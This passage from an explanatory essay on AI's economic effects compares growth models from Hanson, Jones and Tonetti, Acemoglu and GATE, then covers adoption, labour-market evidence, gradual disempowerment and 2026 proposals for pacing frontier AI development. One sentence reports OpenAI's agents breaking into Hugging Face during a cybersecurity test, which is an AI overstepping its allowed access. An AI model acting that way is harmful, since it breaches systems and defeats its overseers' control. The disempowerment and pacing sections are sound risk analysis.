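| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
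| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow, even though growth rises from 2% to 100% in those four years. If AI output more than tripled each year, the takeoff would count as fast.

In the example, an hour of AI work fully replaces an hour of human work in any job. Most of the economic disagreement is about whether that will be true.

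### Hanson's machines, which help workers and then replace them

About 25 years ago, Hanson used a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* to work out what happens before and after machines can do people's jobs. In the model, while computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best, such as arithmetic. They make the people around them more productive, so wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until an employer can use a machine for nearly anything a person does.

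In the simplest version of his model, steady growth follows this rule:

growth = (growth of technology + labour's share × population growth + computers' share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

Hanson chose cautious figures. Labour's share is 25%, computers' is 2% and other capital's is 50%. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of about 35% a year. The rule then gives growth of 4.3% a year, close to what has been observed.

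Once machines can do human work, computers take over labour's share, so theirs rises from 2% to 27% and labour's falls to zero. With everything else unchanged, the rule now gives growth of 45% a year, which doubles the economy every 18 months. Population growth no longer limits the number of workers, because owners can make as many machine workers as they want to pay for, and the price keeps falling.

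In this model, no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. Wages therefore fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People who own a steady share of the machines would still get rich very quickly, so a person's income would come to depend on what they own. If customers insist that people perform some services, and that work continues to earn 5% of total income, wages rise with output again and the economy doubles every 27 months.

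These results depend heavily on the figures used. In another version, where technology improves as the economy gains experience, cutting labour's share from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Hanson also cited his own projection, based on the long history of growth, that the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025 (the median date). The projection was wrong, though he had warned that it was very uncertain.

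The model also assumes, less obviously, that computers keep the same share of spending however cheap they become. Each fall in price therefore adds as much to growth as the last one did. This isn't true of many goods. Farming became far more productive, but people didn't want that much more food, so farming's share of the economy fell towards zero, and even a much better tractor now adds very little to overall growth.

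### Weak links

Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly grow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied this idea to automation. In their model, production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists also call such tasks weak links, or O-rings, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

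Suppose that a tax adviser works 40 hours a week and spends 32 of them on forms and 8 talking to clients. AI then does all the forms in an instant. The adviser can spend the whole week talking to clients and serve five times as many:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

After that, better form-filling AI adds nothing, because the forms already take no time. Output per worker rises fivefold and then stops rising, unless something also speeds up the conversations. If every job changed this way over twenty years, output per worker would grow by about 8% a year during that period and then return to its old pace of growth. A fivefold rise is still large, since it would take more than half a century at 3% a year.

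The adviser also needs five times as many clients. If people want only a little more tax advice, the price will fall and some advisers will have to find other work, as farm workers did.

Weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, can support wages. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people eventually do almost none. Growth stays steady, and labour still receives about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to people are expensive, while everything the machines make is cheap. The falling wages that Hanson describes occur only if machines can do the last essential tasks too.

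Radiology has followed the weak-link pattern so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2012 photograph contest, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. He thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages but automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers.

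Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens if AI can eventually do every kind of work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing that could replace them. This is close to Hanson's conclusion. It doesn't contradict Aghion and colleagues, because they describe an economy where some essential work always remains for people.

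### How much is a third of the economy worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks account for now. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the output of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible. When σ is 1, as Hanson's model implies, a task keeps the same share of spending as it gets cheaper.

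| σ | Gain from infinitely good software (2% of the economy) | Gain from automating half of all paid work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They report that automating half of all paid work, which they take to be the cognitive half, would then raise output by only 18%. Alwyn Young, in a study they cite, estimates the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. This is a slightly different quantity, but using it in the formula would raise the gain to between 31% and 50%.

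The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the 18% increase is better read as the value of the automated work alone. In the tax adviser example, the whole gain came from spending 32 freed hours a week on work that AI couldn't do. If the people whom AI replaced moved into the rest of the economy and raised its output by half, total output would rise by almost 80% instead of 18%. Some of them could probably make that move, though a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician.

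Davidson expects AI's abilities to grow quickly, but in his model even unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold if the stock of buildings and machines and the level of technology stay fixed. Raising output further requires more factories or better technology. He expects AI to provide both, so he thinks this limit will slow growth but not stop it.

History gives the weak-link view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Jones's observation that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has still grown at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps growth would have slowed without those inventions, and AI will only keep it at 2%. But people still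 did most of the thinking after each of those inventions, so this history doesn't show what happens when machines can do that too.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation spreads. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. New ideas improve the machines, and automation helps produce more ideas, so growth speeds up. The result depends mainly on how much faster machines improve at a given task than people do.

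By one estimate, machines in the US private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If AI continues that pattern, growth in income per person would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 would be 13% richer than without any acceleration.

In the computer industry, machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster. If the whole economy behaved like that industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030, approach 10% by 2040 and become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. Jones and Tonetti regard these two cases as extremes. The faster simulation also begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its early dates are already wrong, though the same acceleration could still start later.

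The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite automation of the rest raises output about 3.6 times. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, based on introspection. They suggest this work might include running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. With the slower machines, the paths to an explosion and to permanent weak links look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

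The evidence on how fast tasks were automated in the past is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each machines had done in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. In the version that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario.

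Bayesian Investor thinks even that is too slow and expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between the two professions. An AI researcher who expects machines to do nearly everything by 2035 can fully accept the theory of weak links and still forecast explosive growth, because the theory gives little indication of when the last tasks will be automated.

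### Acemoglu, GATE and the assumption behind each number

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu made the best-known small estimate. He assumed that over ten years AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks and cut the cost of each by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

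Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the figures Acemoglu had chosen. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel got 0.7 points a year using different ones. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of under 1%, and theirs implies about 7%. AI can do far more than it could when Acemoglu wrote, so his figure of 5% of tasks now looks low as a measure of its abilities. But it could still be closer than AI researchers expect to the share of tasks that firms will find profitable to automate by 2034.

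Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model is at the other extreme. Acemoglu fixed the share of tasks AI can do at the start, but in GATE that share rises with the compute put into AI and can approach 100% with enough investment. Investors in the model foresee the returns and put a large part of the world's output into chips, which lets AI take over more tasks and supplies more machines to do them. Growth can then become explosive, which economists usually take to mean more than 30% a year.

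| Forecast | Effect on growth | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year for ten years | AI profitably does about 5% of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year for ten years | The same approach with more favourable figures |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people |
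| GATE | Can pass 30% a year | Enough compute automates nearly every task |
| Hanson | 45% a year after machines replace workers | Cheap computers keep their share of spending |

The forecasts also cover different periods, so both could be right. Acemoglu estimated what AI would add over a single decade, while Hanson described an economy in which machines had already replaced most workers.

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some risks forward, so slow growth wouldn't make the period safe. AI has to improve nearly every link in a chain of tasks to raise output, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at programming could do great damage to the financial system long before AI had much effect on growth.

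### When AI research speeds up and output doesn't

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way AI's abilities could advance without a matching rise in economic output. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on the narrow ones. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore hold while AI remained mediocre at running a warehouse or negotiating a contract.

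Suppose, using invented figures, that algorithms improve by 10% a year and that each 1% improvement raises AI's broad capabilities by 0.5%. Those capabilities then grow by 5% a year. Later, research accelerates and algorithms improve by 40% a year, but each 1% improvement now raises broad capabilities by only 0.1%. Broad capabilities then grow by 4% a year, more slowly than before despite the faster research.

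The link could weaken like this if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was good, and the company may never write down why. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mostly in work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics, games and much of programming.

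Patel argued the opposite, that an AI good only at AI research could build successors that are good at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could happen. A narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. That would remove much of the need for data, and broad capabilities could catch up quickly. Nobody has shown whether today's systems could discover such a method.

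### The effect so far

The measured effect of AI on output is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. These are impressions, and a firm may not notice a gain of 1%, but executives would presumably know if AI had already transformed many of their businesses.

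Gross domestic product (GDP) also misses some of what people gain from AI, because it counts what customers pay, and many people use chatbots for little or nothing. When economists offered people money to give up chatbots, the answers implied that users value them at substantially more than AI companies earn. Health gains could be a larger omission. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give the average person decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on growth.

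Acemoglu's forecast fits the executives' answers well, but so far, so do several of the other forecasts. In the example where AI output triples every year, AI adds only 2% to total output in the first year, yet four years later the economy doubles in a single year. A small effect in 2026 is therefore good evidence against forecasts of a large effect by now, but much weaker evidence about the effect in 2031.

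## Adoption, work and time to adjust on the slower route

AI may have had little effect on output so far because organisations change more slowly than software does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI's future on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI normal because they expect it to transform societies as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Their forecast doesn't require AI to stop improving.

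### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early use by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model was the invention and the AI code editor was the product. Individuals then began making simple apps with it, and eventually software might adapt to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit. A developer can release a better model within months, but a hospital adopting it has to revise its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

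The historical comparison is the electrification of factories. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes a study by the economic historian Paul David, which found that inventors had a working dynamo in the 1870s but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. That required new buildings and new habits, and a better dynamo would not have sped this up much.

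Steam was also slow to bring gains. An IMF (2025) article cites another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries using steam were such a small part of the economy.

In *ai is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike a dynamo, which could not help redesign the factory, AI might plan its own introduction, and it might also need less reorganisation. A firm doesn't rebuild its offices when it hires a remote bookkeeper, and an AI that could do the whole job might fit into the same role. If AI is more like a new employee than a new motor, the dynamo's half-century is a poor guide to how long adoption will take.

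Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the harm from the delay is obvious. A more capable AI system could plan the replacement, but someone would still have to pay for it and get the airlines, unions and regulators to agree.

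### The 2026 version

In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani to restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They have also changed their view of recursive self-improvement. The guide said researchers were nowhere close to it, but the three now take the prospect seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. The first results were the papers that human experts rejected.

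They are impatient with people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new medicines more than drug discovery does, they want to know how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient. So they expect a slow pace but also hope to speed it up.

New models are weak evidence for or against this view. The guide warned against adopting it because GPT-5 had disappointed, and against dropping it after the next breakthrough. A better test is whether use and profits lag behind the models' abilities.

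### How far adoption has got

By late 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% did. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

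Of these figures, McKinsey's best supports Kapoor and colleagues, because it stayed flat while models improved enormously. But a company counts the same whether AI added a tenth of a per cent to its profit or doubled it, so the total effect could have grown while the share stayed flat. In the Census figure, a firm whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot likewise counts the same as one that has handed over its accounts to AI.

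A forecast also needs to account for how fast adoption is growing, not just the quarter of businesses that use AI now. If the ratio of users to non-users, now 1 to 3, doubles every year, half of all businesses will use AI in well under two years. If the ratio grows by a fifth each year, reaching half will take six years. Either would be faster than the adoption of the dynamo.

AI companies hardly fit the pattern, because they use their own models for research as soon as they have them, without waiting for other industries to adopt them. This also casts doubt on the guide's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, since a model can cause harm without any customer adopting it. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

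### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment might hide the first effects on work, because employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for early effects in the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

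Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The researchers partly controlled for this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm in trouble should cut exposed and unexposed jobs alike. But a firm could still have decided, for reasons unrelated to AI, that it had too many junior programmers.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, based on both what a model could do in theory and what people actually used Claude for. Data from a government household survey showed no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. But young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Some of them may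 have stayed in an old job, taken a different one or gone back to college, none of which would count as unemployment.

The AI company's study uses different data from the payroll records and reaches a similar result, though the company has an obvious interest in the subject. Together, the two studies are fair evidence that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, so a small effect in their data is little guide to how those models will affect hiring.

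### What extra time could buy

The usual argument for a slower route is that it gives people time to adjust. Suppose an occupation's workers are spread evenly over forty-year careers, so that one in forty retires each year. If employers' need for workers halves over twenty years, retirements can account for the whole reduction and nobody loses a job. If it halves over five years, retirements cover only an eighth of the workforce, and employers must dismiss another three eighths.

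The drawback of the gentler version is that nobody new enters the occupation for twenty years. Slow change protects people who already have careers but leaves those starting out to adjust, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll records. Retraining helps young people only if they can tell which occupations will still be hiring. A slow route makes that easier but doesn't guarantee it.

A slower route should also give more warning. Weaker systems fail first, in smaller ways, and engineers can study the failures before stronger systems arrive. Governments get more chances to pass a law, see what it does and amend it. But institutions can have decades of warning and still do very little, as the example of air traffic control shows.

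If no developer can race ahead, several are likely to stay close together. Hanson expected this because discoveries leak. Customers can then switch suppliers, and no one company or machine can dictate terms. Competition also has dangers. A company with rivals a few months behind is reluctant to stop and fix a problem, and a bank or an army that prefers human judgment may lose to one that relies on machines.

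### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that last danger. In its scenario, people hand over one function after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer steer the society they live in. This happens without anyone seizing power, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine, or a group with a machine, doing so.

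Their mechanism begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but so is need. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperating. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in some role, and organisations that use it gain on those that don't.
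2. Each substitution makes the organisation a little less dependent on people, so it loses less by ignoring them.
3. People keep their formal powers, but these weaken. Wages buy a smaller share of what the economy makes, so firms pay less attention to what workers want to buy. Officials rely on AI systems whose reasoning voters can't follow.
4. The usual remedies fail together. Voters might regulate the economy, but the firms that earn most of the money can influence the law. Public opinion might resist, but AI systems increasingly produce the news, entertainment and conversation that shape it.

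The competitive pressure would still be there even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. A slower route doesn't remove it and may make the change harder to notice, because no single year contains an event worth resisting.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. A government funded by oil rather than by taxes on wages has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway, the well-known exception, already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and they survived. This suggests that the institutions a society sets up beforehand matter a good deal.

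Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. They do little paid work, but politicians are anxious to please them. Their votes, savings and legal rights give them some influence without any threat to strike. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a society that still needs other people's labour, and that the police and officials who uphold their rights are human. It is much harder to say what would happen to those rights if nobody's labour mattered.

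If essential tasks always need people, the weak links that support wages would support influence too, because those people could refuse to do the tasks. The protection might be narrow, since the owner of a power station can be indispensable while most citizens are not. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone or give a date for when it would become irreversible. Its main contribution to the debate over routes is to separate the danger of having too little time to adapt from the danger of losing influence, which people often treat as one. A society can gradually give away its influence even if it has decades to adapt.

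### Trying to slow down on purpose

So far the slower route has been involuntary, caused by chips running short or ideas getting harder to find. In 2026 many people inside the AI companies asked whether it could be chosen, and more than a thousand of them signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears in a country or in the world. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause because it means choosing a speed, which could go up as well as down. He complains that no one knows how it would work in practice.

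On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but that developers must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. One first step he described was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

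Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial". Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but not by enough to close the gap.

### Why six weeks becomes three days

Six weeks is how late one stage of one model starts, while two to three days is how much later the world reaches a level of ability that may be several models away.

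Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can go on testing ideas with the models they already have, and any better method they find in December can go into the training run in January. What they lose is six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose it would have made research 7% faster than the current one does (an invented figure):

42 days × 0.07 ≈ 3 days of lost progress

The answer would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one, and smaller if Anthropic used the idle chips for experiments. Other companies' models are not late at all.

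Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. He wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a good part of a lead in six weeks. That can be true even if the delay gives everyone else only a few extra days. The delay also gives Anthropic's security staff six weeks to work before there are new weights to steal, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities doesn't include. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether the pause was a real sacrifice, since a company that had just finished pretraining one model might want its chips for post-training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check whether that was the case.

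### Measures that would slow research more

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He compared this wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This is shorter than six weeks but should add up to a longer delay, because the wait repeats with every new model.

| Measure | Event it would delay | Estimated delay |
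|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

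The two figures for artificial superintelligence (ASI) come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that a wait achieves fairly little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's. That model had given very low odds to the speed-up that METR reported, which is a reason to trust the order of the rows more than the number of days.

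The cap in the last row restricts research directly instead of withholding one of its tools. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor verify this, and then move most of the chips now used for capabilities research to other work. They think a year is still too little time to make superintelligence safe, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with limits on which models can do research, because the cap slows research immediately and the limits matter more later.

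OpenAI's Pachocki suggested shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could evade the limits. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would have a high loss on ordinary text. A limit on loss also misses progress made after pretraining, which produced OpenAI's gains for several years.

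All of these measures depend on what competitors do. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, because he thinks safety needs many years of delay and the American lead is much shorter than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the United States slowing down first, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute becomes a bigger advantage as AI does more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by trying to stay in front so that others will imitate its safety practices, also encourages them to race.

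Slowing research would not necessarily slow the changes in working life. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. With that much more compute available to customers, existing models would become cheaper to use, and employers might adopt them sooner.
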